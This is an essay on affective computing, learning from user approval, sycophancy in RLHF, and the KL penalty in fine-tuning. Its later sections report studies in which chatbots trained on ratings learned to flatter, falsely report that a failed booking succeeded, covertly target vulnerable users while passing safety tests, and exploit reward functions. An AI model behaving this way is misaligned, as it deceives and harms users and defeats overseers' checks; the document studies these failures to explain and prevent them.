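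Picard had anticipated part of this in 1995, when she wrote that "recognizing emotions" was shorthand for measuring outward signs that probably correspond to an emotion. She also argued that the signs needn't be universal. A speech recogniser is useful even if it works only for its owner, and an affective computer needs only to find patterns that are consistent for one person in a context it can detect, such as whether that person has just climbed the stairs. In 2012 Hoque, Daniel McDuff and Picard reported that a program could distinguish frustrated smiles from delighted ones with 92% accuracy by how they developed over time, whereas people did worse than chance at identifying the frustrated smiles.

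This reply works well for some systems. The agent in *Face valuing* learned to predict one person's button presses from their expressions, and Jaques and colleagues adjusted for each person's usual expression and tested the result against stated preferences, so neither approach needed to assume that a smile meant happiness. The reply is much weaker for the robot tutor, which converted a general-purpose valence score directly into a reward. Learning what one person's expressions mean also requires other evidence from that person, such as ratings or button presses, so the affective signal can reduce the need for explicit feedback but not eliminate it.

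People may not want to give emotional feedback through cameras. When Picard's group asked nine regular users of a large software package how they would like to give it, none chose video, five chose a button and four wanted something to hit or squeeze.

### European law and simulated feelings

The European Union sided with the critics in its AI Act, adopted in 2024. According to the Act's preamble, systems for inferring emotions have limited reliability, lack specificity and may not generalise. These objections closely follow the criteria Barrett and colleagues had used. Since February 2025 the Act has banned the use of AI to infer emotions in workplaces and educational institutions, except for medical or safety reasons. A commercial version of Gordon and colleagues' robot would probably be illegal in a European preschool. Outside those settings, the Act classes emotion recognition as high-risk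 and requires whoever uses it to inform the people affected.

The Act defines an emotion recognition system as one that works from biometric data, such as faces, voices or heartbeats. This definition generally excludes a program that judges a user's mood only from the words they type, so the Act restricts the kind of signal Jaques and colleagues used in 2018 far more than the kind they used in 2019.

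*RLVER* (2025) trains a language model to be empathetic using a simulated user's emotions instead of real people's. The model talks to a program that plays the user and updates an emotion score during the conversation, and this score is the reward. After this training, a medium-sized model matched the leading proprietary models of the time on the Sentient Benchmark, a test of emotional support, and kept its general reasoning ability.

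The method's rewards are "verifiable" in the sense that anyone can check how the simulator arrived at its score. A simulated user cannot smile in frustration unless somebody has designed it to, so training leaves out the mismatch between feeling and expression that caused so much trouble for camera-based systems. The Sentient Benchmark scores models with simulated users of the same design, much as dialogue researchers before 2005 tested policies on the simulator they had used for training. A model could therefore do well by learning what raises that simulator's score, and only conversations with distressed people would show whether it also comforts them.

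## Pleasing users and serving them

Reynolds and Picard (2001), in *Designing for Affective Interactions*, wrote that adapting a computer to serve someone better requires knowing which of its actions pleased or displeased them. They treат pleasing people as evidence of serving them, which it usually is, but an action can do one without the other. Approval is any favourable reaction that a system can record, such as a thumbs-up, a high rating or a decision to carry on talking. Benefit means that the person ends up better off, judged by their own goals and by what they would think if they knew the facts.

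Suppose someone who sleeps badly tells a chatbot that a glass of wine at bedtime helps, and asks whether to keep it up. The chatbot could congratulate them on finding what works, or it could say that alcohol does help people fall asleep but tends to disturb their sleep later in the night. The second answer is more useful, but the first may well get more thumbs-ups. NJFun's learned policy completed more tasks without earning better ratings, so benefit can rise while approval stays flat. The danger in training a system on approval is that approval will rise while benefit does not.

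Researchers call the first answer about wine sycophantic. Sycophancy is the tendency to affirm what a user believes or implies even when it is false or unwise. Being polite or agreeing with someone who is right is not sycophancy, but *EvalSafetyGap* (2026), a survey of how developers evaluate language models, warns that a test which counts only surface agreement will confuse them with it.

### Do people reward flattery?

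According to one argument, training on approval produces flattery because people reward answers that agree with them or praise them, the reward model learns to do the same, and training then makes such answers more common.

Evidence for the first step is older than RLHF. In *Silicon sycophants*, Fogg and Nass (1997) had 41 people work with a computer on a cooperative task. The computer gave some of them sincere praise, some flattery and the rest neutral feedback. People in the flattery group knew the praise was unrelated to their performance. Even so, they felt better than people who got neutral feedback, thought they had performed better, and had a higher opinion of the interaction and the computer. They reacted much like the people who received sincere praise.

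Fogg and Nass concluded that flattery from a computer has the same general effects as flattery from a person, but they compared their results with earlier psychology research, not with a human flatterer. The experiment was also small, with about 14 people in each group. The most useful finding for training is that people rated the computer more highly even when they knew its praise was empty. Telling users that a chatbot tends to flatter them may therefore do little to stop them from rewarding the flattery.

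In *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models*, Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2023) studied flattery that endorses people's mistakes, as distinct from praise for their work. They found that five AI assistants trained on human feedback were sycophantic across four kinds of writing task. In existing preference data, people were more likely to choose an answer if it matched the user's views, and both people and reward models sometimes chose a well-written sycophantic answer over a correct one.

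*From Preference Data to Personalization* (2026) narrows that finding by also considering whether agreement was warranted. In three collections of human choices, the preferred answers were somewhat more validating on average. But ties were common, and the difference varied in size between collections and was often largest where agreement was appropriate. Human choices therefore favour flattery only on some subjects, with some users and under some instructions to raters.

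People can also approve of advice that does them no good. Myra Cheng (2025) reported experiments in which some participants imagined being in a dispute and others discussed a real past conflict with an AI model. Those who got sycophantic responses became surer that they were right and less willing to apologise or change their behaviour. Later work from the same group, cited in *From Preference Data to Personalization*, found that people can prefer and trust such advice. Some participants may have been right, but an adviser that always takes the user's side can't help them find out whether they were.

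### How training enlarges a small bias

Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, worked out when the other two steps hold. For the second step, they considered every pair of answers in which one endorses a user's false belief and the other corrects it. The Bradley–Terry formula converts how often people pick the endorsement into a score gap between the two answers. If people's choices fit the formula, the reward model will favour agreement on average exactly when the average of these gaps is positive.

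It can be negative even if people usually prefer to hear that they are right, because a few excellent corrections in the data can outweigh a widespread mild preference for agreement. Suppose an endorsement of the bedtime wine beats nine of ten possible corrections 60% of the time, which implies a gap of 0.41 in its favour for each pair. The tenth correction is so clear and kind that the endorsement beats it only 1% of the time, a gap of −4.6. The average gap is about −0.09, so the reward slightly favours correction, although the endorsement wins 54% of all comparisons.

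The third step depends on the KL-penalised objective. The policy that maximises it multiplies the prior policy's probability for each answer by $e^{r/\beta}$ and rescales the results to add up to 1. It follows that

$$\frac{P_{\text{new}}(\text{agree})}{P_{\text{new}}(\text{correct})} = \frac{P_{\text{old}}(\text{agree})}{P_{\text{old}}(\text{correct})} \times \frac{\mathbb{E}\big[e^{r/\beta} \mid \text{agree}\big]}{\mathbb{E}\big[e^{r/\beta} \mid \text{correct}\big]}$$

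where the averages run over the prior policy's answers of each kind. Say the prior policy endorses the wine 20% of the time, every endorsement scores half a point more than every correction, and $\beta$ is 0.2. Half a point corresponds to people preferring the endorsement 62% of the time. The last fraction is then $e^{2.5}$, or about 12, and the tuned model endorses the wine 75% of the time. A fairly mild preference has become a strong habit. If corrections score half a point more instead, the same training cuts endorsements from 20% to 2%.

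When scores vary within each group, a few agreeing answers with exceptionally high scores can dominate the averages, and their influence grows as the penalty weakens. The direction of the change can therefore depend on how hard developers optimise.

Shapira and colleagues tested how often publicly available reward models favour agreement with the user. They took factual questions and had the user either suggest a wrong answer or challenge the model's first one, then collected 64 agreeing and 64 correcting answers to each prompt. The reward models gave the agreeing answers a higher average score on roughly 30% to 40% of prompts. The researchers then drew several answers at a time from a language model and kept the one with the highest score. Drawing more answers made agreement more common on prompts where the reward favoured it and rarer on prompts where the reward favoured correction.

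A model tuned with RLHF also agreed with users' errors more often overall than the model it started from, even though the reward favoured correction on most prompts. One likely reason is that the starting model already corrected users on most of those prompts, so tuning had little room to improve it there and much more room to make it worse on the others.

These experiments started from finished reward models, so they tested what optimisation does with a biased reward but not whether biased raters had caused the bias. Shapira and colleagues offer a proof of that link, which assumes unlimited data. They also conjecture, but did not test, that the bias is strongest when the person who wrote the prompt judges the answers, since someone who holds a misconception will tend to find it convincing in an answer too. If they are right, users such as the callers to the Cambridge system know better than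 hired labellers what they wanted, but may be worse at judging whether their own premises were true.

Shapira and colleagues propose subtracting a fixed penalty from the reward whenever an answer endorses a false belief. In the wine example, the smallest penalty that stops training from increasing sycophancy is half a point, which exactly cancels the gap. This method needs a program that can recognise endorsement, even when it is implied, and a model trained against such a program may learn to endorse false beliefs in ways the program misses. They left testing the minimal penalty for later work.

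### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

On 25 April 2025 OpenAI finished releasing an update to GPT-4o, one of the models behind ChatGPT. Among other changes, the update added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. The updated model flattered people, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. OpenAI began withdrawing it three days later. In *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025), OpenAI first attributed the problem to focusing too much on short-term feedback. In *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), it explained that several changes that had each looked beneficial had together weakened the main reward signal, which had been keeping sycophancy in check, and that user ratings had probably added to the shift.

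The episode fits the argument well, but it does not show what effect the ratings had on their own, because the same update also changed how the model used memory and fresher data. OpenAI also called its assessment an early one.

A small group of users tried the update before its release and seemed to like it. Some expert testers thought the model "felt" slightly off, but none of the pre-release evaluations measured sycophancy, and OpenAI released the update because of the users' reactions. It later said this was the wrong decision. The user trial was unlikely to catch the problem because it measured the same kind of approval that the model had learned to win.

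### Learning whom to manipulate

In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) studied how far training on such ratings could change a chatbot's behaviour. Over several rounds, they trained a small chatbot that had already had safety training on the approval of users simulated by a language model.

In one setting, users wanted to book a trip, but the chatbot's booking tool failed. Users could not see the failure and tended to react badly when the chatbot admitted it. The chatbot learned to say that the booking had gone through, or to talk users out of the trip, for example by casting doubt on the weather in New York. The researchers then had another model remove harmful conversations from the training data. This stopped the lying, but the chatbot talked users out of the trip instead, which is harder to detect.

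In another setting, users told the chatbot about harmful temptations, such as taking drugs, and some rewarded it for encouraging them. Even when only 2% of users did so, the chatbot learned to identify them from descriptions of their character. It encouraged them and gave everyone else sensible advice. Standard tests for sycophancy and toxicity mostly missed the change. Adding ordinary safety examples, up to three-quarters of the training data, did little to reduce the harm but improved the chatbot's scores on those tests.

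All the users were simulated, and the researchers had designed them to reward bad behaviour. The experiment therefore shows what behaviour training will produce if such users exist, but not how common they are. The 2% result makes this limitation less serious, since it is quite plausible that a few people in a hundred would reward a chatbot for telling them what they want to hear.

Standard RLHF with paid raters offers some protection against tricks tailored to one person, because the model usually has no information about who will judge its answer. It can still learn tricks that work on raters in general. A system that adapts to each user, as Cobot did, avoids the drawbacks of a pooled reward but loses that protection.

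### The case for emotional skill

There are still reasons for a computer to take people's feelings into account. Picard (2005) cited a British survey of 1,250 people in which three-quarters admitted to swearing at their computers. She and her colleagues argued that frustration harms people's work, learning and well-being, and that a machine that causes some of it should help relieve it.

Their main evidence was the experiment in which sympathy kept people playing a dull game. *This Computer Responds to User Frustration* (Klein, Moon and Picard, 1999) found that letting people report their frustration without responding to it worked no better than ignoring it. The sympathetic program named the feeling, asked whether it had understood correctly, and apologised on the computer's behalf for a "crummy experience". People who used it did not report more irritation afterwards, which counts against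 the idea that they kept playing because it had annoyed them.

Playing time would still make a poor reward. People who had suffered delays in the first game also played the second one longer than people who hadn't, whichever program they had used. Klein and colleagues put this down to pleasant surprise at a game that now worked. A system rewarded for playing time could therefore learn to cause delays early on and then stop. In a longer paper, published in 2002, they also acknowledged that people might misuse the technique.

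A stronger version of the defence is that people do better with an adviser they like. In psychotherapy, patients who trust their therapist and feel they are working together tend to have better results. In *Establishing and Maintaining Long-Term Human-Computer Relationships* (2005), Bickmore and Picard tested whether a computer could achieve something similar. They gave pedometers to 101 people who wanted to exercise more and asked them to record their activity for a month. Two of the three groups also had a daily conversation of about ten minutes with Laura, an animated exercise adviser. Laura spoke aloud, and people chose their replies from a menu. With one of these groups, she also made small talk, joked, expressed sympathy and referred back to earlier conversations.

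| Measure | No adviser | Plain Laura | Sociable Laura | p, sociable vs plain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Liking for Laura (1 to 7) | – | 4.61 | 5.21 | 0.02 |
| Bond with Laura, day 27 (1 to 7) | – | 4.33 | 4.64 | 0.01 |
| Chose a sentimental goodbye | – | 35% | 69% | 0.004 |
| Active days a week, end of month | 5.32 | 6.25 | 6.22 | 0.40 |
| Active days a week, at follow-up | 3.08 | 3.88 | 3.67 | 0.50 |

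People liked the sociable version of Laura more than the plain one, and three of them pleaded with the researchers to leave her running. But they had no more active days, meaning days with more than 30 minutes of moderate exercise, than people with the plain version. Training that rewarded liking would therefore have favoured the sociable version, while training that rewarded exercise would have favoured neither.

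Among people who had exercised least at the start, those with either version of Laura were active on 5.66 days a week by the end of the month, compared with 3.36 for those without her. Bickmore and Picard picked out this subgroup only after the study had begun, so the result is weaker evidence than a planned comparison would be. It suggests that daily goal-setting with an adviser may help, but there is no sign that friendliness adds to the effect.

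They pointed out that the study was too small and too short to settle the matter. Friendliness might matter most over a year, when people drop out of exercise programmes, because an adviser can't help someone who has stopped using it. That is a fair defence, but the study also gives some reason to doubt it. By the follow-up, 63% of those who finished were exercising no more than before they started, and the drop was sharpest among those who had used the sociable Laura. Some people had also tired of her repetition, and a few said it had reduced their motivation.

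### Which warnings anticipated this?

The best-known early warning came from Joseph Weizenbaum, whose program ELIZA (1966) imitated a psychotherapist, largely by turning people's statements back into questions. In *Computer Power and Human Reason* (1976) he recalled that his secretary, who had watched him develop it, asked him to leave the room while she talked to it. He was disturbed that people so readily believed the program understood them, and he argued that computers should not take over work that calls for human understanding and respect, whether or not they could do it. He anticipated how readily people would confide in chatbots. In 2025 OpenAI said it had not paid enough attention to people using ChatGPT for deeply personal advice. But Weizenbaum's warning was not about sycophancy learned from approval, since ELIZA's script stayed the same however people reacted.

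Bickmore and Picard came closer, warning that marketers could exploit people's trust in a sociable agent, and that people who relied on such agents to anchor their beliefs and emotions would be open to manipulation. They recommended educating users, which is sensible, although the people in Fogg and Nass's experiment had been told that the computer's praise was unrelated to their performance and responded to it anyway. They also feared that agents might replace human relationships. Cheng's results point to a slightly different harm, that AI makes users less willing to repair the relationships they have.

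According to CBHD's *Affective computing an update*, Picard's 1997 book had a chapter on the short- and long-term implications of her research. Of her warnings, the closest to the later evidence is that companies might soothe customers instead of fixing products. The chatbot did almost exactly this when its booking tool failed. Picard had in mind a company's decision, but the chatbot learned the tactic through training, without anyone choosing it.

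Picard and Klein also asked whether it is right to build machines that pretend to care. This is a real question, but it is separate from whether a machine tells people only what they want to hear, because a machine that feigns sympathy can still tell someone an unwelcome truth, and one that shows no sympathy can agree with everything. One of Laura's users didn't know whether Laura had feelings, but said "it worked for me and I'm happy."

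Consent and emotional privacy are separate problems too. In *Affective Sensors, Privacy, and Ethical Contracts* (2004), Reynolds and Picard proposed that designers state which emotions a system will detect, who will see the results and what they will use them for. In an online survey with 64 usable responses, people read about music and news services that sensed their emotions. Those who also read such a contract rated the services' respect for their privacy at 3.4 out of 7, compared with 2.6 for those who didn't, but they were no more willing to use the services. The contract may have raised the ratings partly because it asked people to imagine that the service had kept its promises for a month. Even full consent would not have prevented the GPT-4o problem, because someone who knowingly agrees to train a chatbot with their ratings can still reward it for flattery.

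When these warnings mention manipulation, they mostly assume that a person or company intends it. By 2000, researchers had enough evidence to see that it could happen without anyone intending it. Fogg and Nass had shown that empty praise raised people's ratings of a computer, and Walker was training ELVIS to maximise a prediction of such ratings. Together, the two results imply that a system trained this way will learn to flatter users if it can. ELVIS could not, because its prepared moves included no compliments.

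## Keeping a tuned model close to its pretrained original

ELVIS chose from a fixed menu of prompts, which limited the damage from a faulty reward, but a neural network that composes text word by word has no such menu. With a vocabulary of 10,000 words, there are $10^{40}$ possible ten-word sentences, nearly all of them nonsense. Training on human writing teaches a network to avoid the nonsense, but further training on a reward can undo this. By 2016, researchers tuning text networks had several partial remedies, and the one that RLHF inherited came from a project on melodies.

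### Rewards for finished sentences

The text networks of the time learned to predict each word of a human sentence from the words before it. Ranzato, Chopra and colleagues (2015), in *Sequence Level Training with Recurrent Neural Networks*, pointed out two problems with this. In training, the network always continued a correct sentence, but in use it continued its own, so one bad word could lead to more. It also learned to predict single words, although researchers judged the finished text, using BLEU for translations and ROUGE-2 for summaries. ROUGE-2 measures how many of the word pairs in a human summary also appear in the machine's.

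Reinforcement learning can address both problems. The network generates a whole sentence, the score is the reward, and training makes the words of better-than-average sentences more probable. This never worked when training started from a random network, because random strings of words almost never score well. Ranzato and colleagues therefore started from a pretrained network. At first they applied the reward only to the last two or three words of each sentence and used ordinary next-word training for the rest. They then extended the rewarded part backwards until it covered the whole sentence.

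ROUGE-2 rose from 13.0 to 16.2 for summaries, and BLEU rose from 17.7 to 20.7 for German–English translations. But the gains were specific to the score the network was trained on. A summariser tuned on ROUGE-2 scored 5.8 on BLEU, compared with 8.2 for the untuned one.

Bahdanau, Brakel and colleagues (2016), in *An Actor-Critic Algorithm for Sequence Prediction*, also used BLEU as the reward for translation, with a second network to estimate the value of each possible next word. They noticed that the tuned network tended to become deterministic. A network that makes the same choice every time produces no alternatives to compare, so it can learn little more. In some runs they mixed in a small amount of ordinary training on human translations, which helped. On one German–English test, BLEU was 27.56 before tuning, 27.75 with the reward alone and 28.53 with the mixture. *From Credit Assignment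 to Entropy Regularization* (2018) found that such a mixture helped keep training stable even with an algorithm that already rewarded variety.

Conversation is harder because there is no single correct reply to compare with. In *Deep Reinforcement Learning for Dialogue Generation*, Li, Monroe and colleagues (2016) wrote three rewards by hand and had two copies of a chatbot talk to each other. The first reward favoured remarks unlikely to get a dull answer, such as "I have no idea". The second penalised a speaker for repeating its previous turn. The third, for coherence, counted for half the total. It favoured replies to which the pretrained network gave a high probability in context, and from which a second network could predict the previous remark.

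Judges preferred the tuned chatbot to the version it started from by 72% to 12% on simulated conversations, but by only 40% to 36% on single replies. In some conversations, the two copies of the chatbot still asked for each other's name and age over and over. The second reward did not prevent this, because it compared only consecutive turns by the same speaker. Li and colleagues wrote that the system would ideally receive real rewards from people.

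None of these methods penalized a network for moving away from its pretrained version. Bahdanau and colleagues' mixture pulled the network towards particular human translations, so it needed one for every training sentence. Li and colleagues' coherence reward came closer, since it relied on the pretrained network's own probabilities. In translation, BLEU itself also gave some protection against nonsense, which seldom matches a human translation. Rules about what makes a melody pleasant, or a model of what people like, offer no such protection.

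### The mathematics of KL control

Jaques, Gu and colleagues (2017), in *Sequence Tutor*, the fuller account of the music experiments first posted in November 2016, took their solution from control theory. They credited KL control to Emanuel Todorov's work of 2007 and to papers by Hilbert Kappen and colleagues and Konrad Rawlik and colleagues in 2012. In KL control, an agent earns rewards but pays for departing from a prior policy. If $p(x)$ is the prior policy's probability for an output $x$, and $q(x)$ is the new policy's, the aim is to maximise

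$$J(q) = \frac{\mathbb{E}_q[r(x)]}{c} - \mathrm{KL}(q \,\|\, p)$$

The constant $c$ sets the strength of the penalty for moving away from the pretrained model. Multiplying every term by $c$ gives the objective that Ziegler and colleagues later used, with $c$ written as $\beta$.

This problem has an exact solution, which Shapira and colleagues used in their analysis of sycophancy. The number $Z$ makes the probabilities add up to 1:

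$$q^*(x) = \frac{p(x)\,e^{r(x)/c}}{Z}, \qquad Z = \sum_x p(x)\,e^{r(x)/c}$$

To see that nothing does better, take logarithms of the first equation, which gives $r(x)/c = \log\frac{q^*(x)}{p(x)} + \log Z$. Substituting this into the objective gives

$$J(q) = \sum_x q(x)\left[\frac{r(x)}{c} - \log\frac{q(x)}{p(x)}\right] = \log Z - \mathrm{KL}(q \,\|\, q^*)$$

The first term doesn't depend on $q$. The KL divergence in the second is never negative and equals zero only when the two sets of probabilities are identical. So $J$ is highest when $q = q^*$.

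Suppose someone tells a chatbot that they have had a bad day, and the chatbot has only three possible replies. The last three columns show the best policy at different strengths of the penalty for departing from the pretrained model.

| Reply | Prior probability | Reward | $c=2$ | $c=1$ | $c=0.5$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| "I don't know" | 0.70 | 0 | 0.54 | 0.24 | 0.003 |
| "I'm sorry" | 0.29 | 1 | 0.37 | 0.27 | 0.01 |
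| The third reply | 0.01 | 5 | 0.09 | 0.50 | 0.99 |

The third reply might be "What happened?", a good question that the chatbot seldom asks, or it might be nonsense that happens to score well. The formula adjusts both in the same way, since it depends only on how rare the reply was before tuning and how high it scores. A developer who trusts the reward can set a low penalty on rare replies, but one who doesn't needs a high penalty, which also holds back the good ones.

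In general, a reply that was 1,000 times rarer than another before tuning needs a reward $6.9c$ points higher to become equally probable. Most nonsense is far rarer than that, which is why the penalty keeps text fluent so well.

### Two similar techniques

Many reinforcement learning algorithms limit how far the policy can move in a single update, often with a KL divergence too. According to Jaques and colleagues, Rawlik's original algorithm did this by using the policy from the previous round as the prior. Such a limit makes training steadier, but the prior moves with the policy, so after enough small steps the chatbot could still give the third reply every time. Jaques and colleagues instead compared the policy with a fixed prior throughout training.

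An entropy bonus is a reward for variety. Entropy, $H(q)$, is highest when all outputs are equally probable and zero when one output is certain. The KL penalty contains an entropy bonus, because

$$-\mathrm{KL}(q \,\|\, p) = \mathbb{E}_q[\log p(x)] + H(q)$$

The first term on the right favours outputs that are probable under the prior policy. An entropy bonus alone omits this term, which is equivalent to using a prior that assigns all outputs the same probability. With such a prior, the chatbot would give the third reply 82% of the time at $c=2$, compared with 9% under KL control. If that reply is nonsense, the bonus does little to suppress it, because a flat prior makes nonsense as probable as any other output.

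In 2019, Ziegler and colleagues tuned a language model to continue passages from novels in a positive tone. The reward came from a program that recognised positive reviews. Without a KL penalty, the model answered every passage with the same string, which included "These These These sound flowed instantly easily easily easily". When an entropy bonus replaced the penalty, the model produced more varied gibberish. The program rated both outputs as 99.97% likely to be positive.

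### Sequence Tutor

Jaques and colleagues made three copies of their pretrained melody network. They used two for learning and froze the third, which supplied the prior probability of each note. Tuning changes the network's weights, so without the frozen copy there would be no original to compare with. Jaques and colleagues argued that the earlier translation and dialogue methods overwrote what the networks had learned from data.

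They compared three learning rules:

- Q-learning adds $\log p$ to the reward for each note and leaves out the entropy term. The best policy then always makes the same choice. In the chatbot example, that would be the third reply at $c=1$ and "I don't know" at $c=2$. To restore variety, the researchers turned the learned values back into probabilities when they generated melodies.
- Ψ-learning, a generalisation of Rawlik's algorithm, keeps the entropy term, so the learned values give the probabilities directly.
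- G-learning has the same objective as Ψ-learning, but the network learns only a correction. The program multiplies the correction by the frozen copy's probabilities at every note.

All three methods give the same final probabilities for a single choice. They can differ over a whole melody, because Q-learning scores each note as if the best possible note will always follow, while the other two average over the notes likely to follow.

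Jaques and colleagues based the reward on a composition textbook, turning its advice into rules and assigning points to each. The table shows how well 100,000 melodies from each network followed some of these rules.

| Measure | Before tuning | Q | Ψ | G |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Excessively repeated notes | 63.3% | 0.0% | 0.02% | 0.03% |
| Notes outside the key | 0.1% | 1.0% | 0.6% | 28.7% |
| Melodies starting on the keynote | 0.9% | 28.8% | 28.7% | 0.0% |
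| Large leaps resolved | 77.2% | 91.1% | 90.0% | 52.2% |
| Melodies with a single highest note | 64.7% | 56.4% | 59.4% | 37.1% |
| Notes belonging to a motif | 5.9% | 75.7% | 73.8% | 69.3% |

Results depended heavily on how many points were at stake. A melody lost 100 points for an excessively repeated note, and such notes almost vanished. It earned only 3 points, awarded at the end, for having a single highest note, and slightly fewer melodies had one after tuning. The poor results of G-learning are more surprising, since in theory it should reach the same policy as Ψ-learning.

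Listeners recruited online then gave 192 ratings comparing pairs of melodies. They significantly preferred all three tuned networks to the original, and Q and Ψ to G. This is good evidence that tuning improved the melodies, but little evidence about the penalty, because the listeners did not hear a network tuned on the rules alone. The frozen copy gave that network's notes an average probability of about 0.026, the same as choosing at random among the 38 possible actions. The three networks that used the prior did better on this measure, but they had been trained on it.

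The rewards were all hand-written rules. The closest thing to human feedback in the training was that the researchers chose $c = 0.5$ because the melodies it produced sounded best to them.

### A chain of carbon atoms

The second experiment in *Sequence Tutor* generated candidate drug molecules, written as strings of characters. Creatine, for example, is written "CN(CC(=O)O)C(=N)N". A network trained on such strings produced valid molecules only about a third of the time. The researchers rewarded it for validity, ease of synthesis, a general drug-likeness score, and a high partition coefficient, which measures how readily a substance dissolves in an oily liquid rather than in water.

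The network exploited this reward by repeatedly producing the very simple molecule "N" or long chains such as "CCCCC", which have an unrealistically high partition coefficient. Jaques and colleagues added penalties for strings that were shorter, or had more carbon atoms in a row, than any in the training data.

After this repair, the share of valid molecules rose from 30.3% to 35.8%, and the molecules became easier to make. The average logarithm of the partition coefficient rose from 2.07 to 4.21, so the typical coefficient itself rose more than a hundredfold. But drug-likeness fell from 0.678 to 0.417, although it was part of the reward. The tuned network favoured simple, carbon-rich molecules, which score well on the other measures. Carbon is also the most common symbol in chemical strings, so the prior policy gave it a high probability.

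In general, the penalty discourages strange outputs, which include many exploits, but it does little to discourage an exploit that resembles ordinary data. In this case, people had to notice the problem and change the reward.

### From melodies to human judgements

*Way Off-Policy Batch Deep Reinforcement Learning of Implicit Human Preferences in Dialog* (Jaques, Ghandeharioun and colleagues, 2019) used the same objective for chatbots that learned from users' reactions in recorded conversations. Learning from recordings is another reason to use the penalty. An algorithm that picks the reply with the highest estimated value tends to pick replies whose value it has overestimated, usually because the recordings contain few like them. It can't test these replies on users, so it can't correct its estimates. The penalty keeps it close to replies to which the pretrained network gives high probability,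 which the recordings are more likely to cover.

Part of the reward was for asking questions, which a chatbot can do regardless of how the user reacts. A chatbot trained without the penalty asked a question in every turn and always used the maximum of 30 tokens, with lines such as "that sounds so exciting. how do you work for you". Chatbots trained with the penalty became polite and cheerful. People rated the chatbots on five qualities, each from 1 to 7. Total scores averaged 14.0 to 14.7 for chatbots trained with the penalty and 10.6 to 11.9 for those trained without it.

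In a footnote, Jaques and colleagues also compared the chatbots tuned with the penalty to the pretrained network. The tuned chatbots got better reactions from users, but no better ratings for quality. The penalty had kept tuning from making the chatbots worse, but the rewards had led to little measurable improvement. The researchers thought this was because the rewards did not fully capture what makes a good conversation.

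Later in 2019, Ziegler and colleagues combined the penalty with a reward model trained on people's choices. They stated its origin: "Following Jaques et al. (2017; 2019), we use a KL constraint". The penalty kept the policy near the kind of text on which the reward model is valid, and it also acted as an entropy bonus. It also helped define their story-continuation tasks, because labellers chose the happiest or most vividly descriptive continuation and the researchers relied on the penalty to keep the text coherent and on topic.

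With a fixed $\beta$, different training runs ended up at very different distances from the prior policy, which made them hard to compare. In some experiments the researchers therefore set a target for the divergence and had a program adjust $\beta$ to reach it. At each update, the program raised $\beta$ by up to 2% if the divergence was above the target and lowered it by up to 2% if it was below. The target for happy continuations was 10 nats, which makes a typical 24-token continuation about 22,000 times as probable as it was under the prior policy, or about one and a half times as probable per token.

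Even with the penalty, Ziegler and colleagues got better results on summaries when they kept collecting judgements of the model's output as it changed and retrained the reward model on them. For the simpler story tasks, judgements of the original model's text were enough.

A coding error showed what the penalty does when the reward is badly wrong. The error reversed the sign of the reward, which would normally have produced gibberish, but it also reversed the sign of the penalty, so the model stayed close to natural language. Labellers had instructions to give sexually explicit text very low ratings, so the model learned to write nothing else, however innocent the opening, and its fluency made the output worse than gibberish. The researchers were asleep and discovered this only when training had finished.

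### The tuned model as an updated belief

In *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference*, Korbak, Perez and Buckley (2022) argued that the penalty changes the nature of the problem. They thought few people understood why it was there, and it can look like a patch to stop reinforcement learning from going wrong.

The POMDP dialogue systems used Bayesian inference when they multiplied each town's probability by how well it fitted the caller's latest answer. The best policy under KL control has the same form, with the pretrained model as the prior and $e^{r(x)/c}$ as the evidence, where $c$ is the weight on the KL penalty. When $c$ is large, the reward counts as weak evidence, so the model changes only a little. The evidence gets stronger as $c$ falls, and is close to certain when $c$ is very small.

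Without the penalty, the best policy gives the highest-scoring output every time. Korbak and colleagues called this distribution collapse and stressed that it would happen even with a perfect reward. If a model's best joke scores 9.1 and its second best scores 9.0, a policy that only maximises reward will tell everyone the same joke. The penalty preserves variety because its target spreads probability over many outputs.

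The Bayesian view also separates choosing a target from reaching it. Suppose a developer wants a chatbot that never swears but otherwise talks as before. The target is the original model's probabilities over replies, with every reply containing a swear word removed and the rest scaled up. Training can approximate this target, and so can a program that discards unacceptable replies and samples another from the original model. *Agentic Monte Carlo* (2026), a paper on simulating reinforcement learning for black-box agents, proves the same equivalence for an agent's whole sequence of states. It describes the result as known from earlier work that treated control as inference.

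Korbak and colleagues went further and suggested that reinforcement learning is the wrong framework for tuning language models. They argued that maximising reward without a KL term makes models degenerate, while methods that match a target distribution without reinforcement learning work well. The argument is persuasive about what keeps text fluent and varied, but less so about what makes a tuned model useful, because the target distribution depends on the reward, and a bad reward gives a bad target with or without reinforcement learning.

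They acknowledged that their account gave little help in choosing $\beta$. They also acknowledged that it did not explain why, in other researchers' experiments, the average reward had risen roughly in proportion to the square root of the KL divergence. By that pattern, doubling the gain in reward takes about four times the divergence.

A companion paper, *On Reinforcement Learning and Distribution Matching for Fine-Tuning Language Models* (Korbak, Dymetman and colleagues, 2022), discusses goals that a penalised reward cannot express, such as having half of a model's texts mention women. No score for a single text can represent this goal, because whether another text should mention women depends on how many of the others do. Methods that start from an explicit target distribution can include it. The paper also proved the formula for the best policy, which Ziegler and colleagues had stated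 without a derivation.

### The penalty after 2022

*Direct Preference Optimization* (2023) removed the separate reward model and the reinforcement learning, but kept the comparison with the prior policy. The method follows from rearranging the formula for the best policy:

$$r(x,y) = \beta \log \frac{q^*(y \mid x)}{p(y \mid x)} + \beta \log Z(x)$$

Here $x$ is the question and $y$ the answer. The Bradley–Terry formula uses only the difference between two answers' scores, so $Z(x)$, which is the same for both, cancels out. The probability that people prefer answer A to answer B depends only on how much the model's probability of giving each answer has changed since tuning began. A developer can therefore adjust the language model directly until it predicts people's choices.

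If $\beta$ is 0.5 and tuning has doubled the probability of A and halved that of B, the model implies that people prefer A two-thirds of the time. If $\beta$ is 0.1, the same change implies only 53%, so the model has to move much further to represent the same preference. The formula that fits the choices therefore still contains a penalty for moving. In the original experiments, the method matched or improved on standard RLHF in summarisation and single replies, and was much simpler to run.

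The value of an explicit penalty in ordinary RLHF is less clear. *Conditioning Predictive Models* (2023) reports that it often makes little difference compared with stopping training once the model has moved a set distance from the original. In the experiments it cites, the penalty raised the reward model's scores at the same distance but did not improve the quality those scores were supposed to predict. PPO, the usual algorithm and the one Ziegler and colleagues used, also already limits each update. These findings suggest that limiting the total distance matters more than how developers do it.

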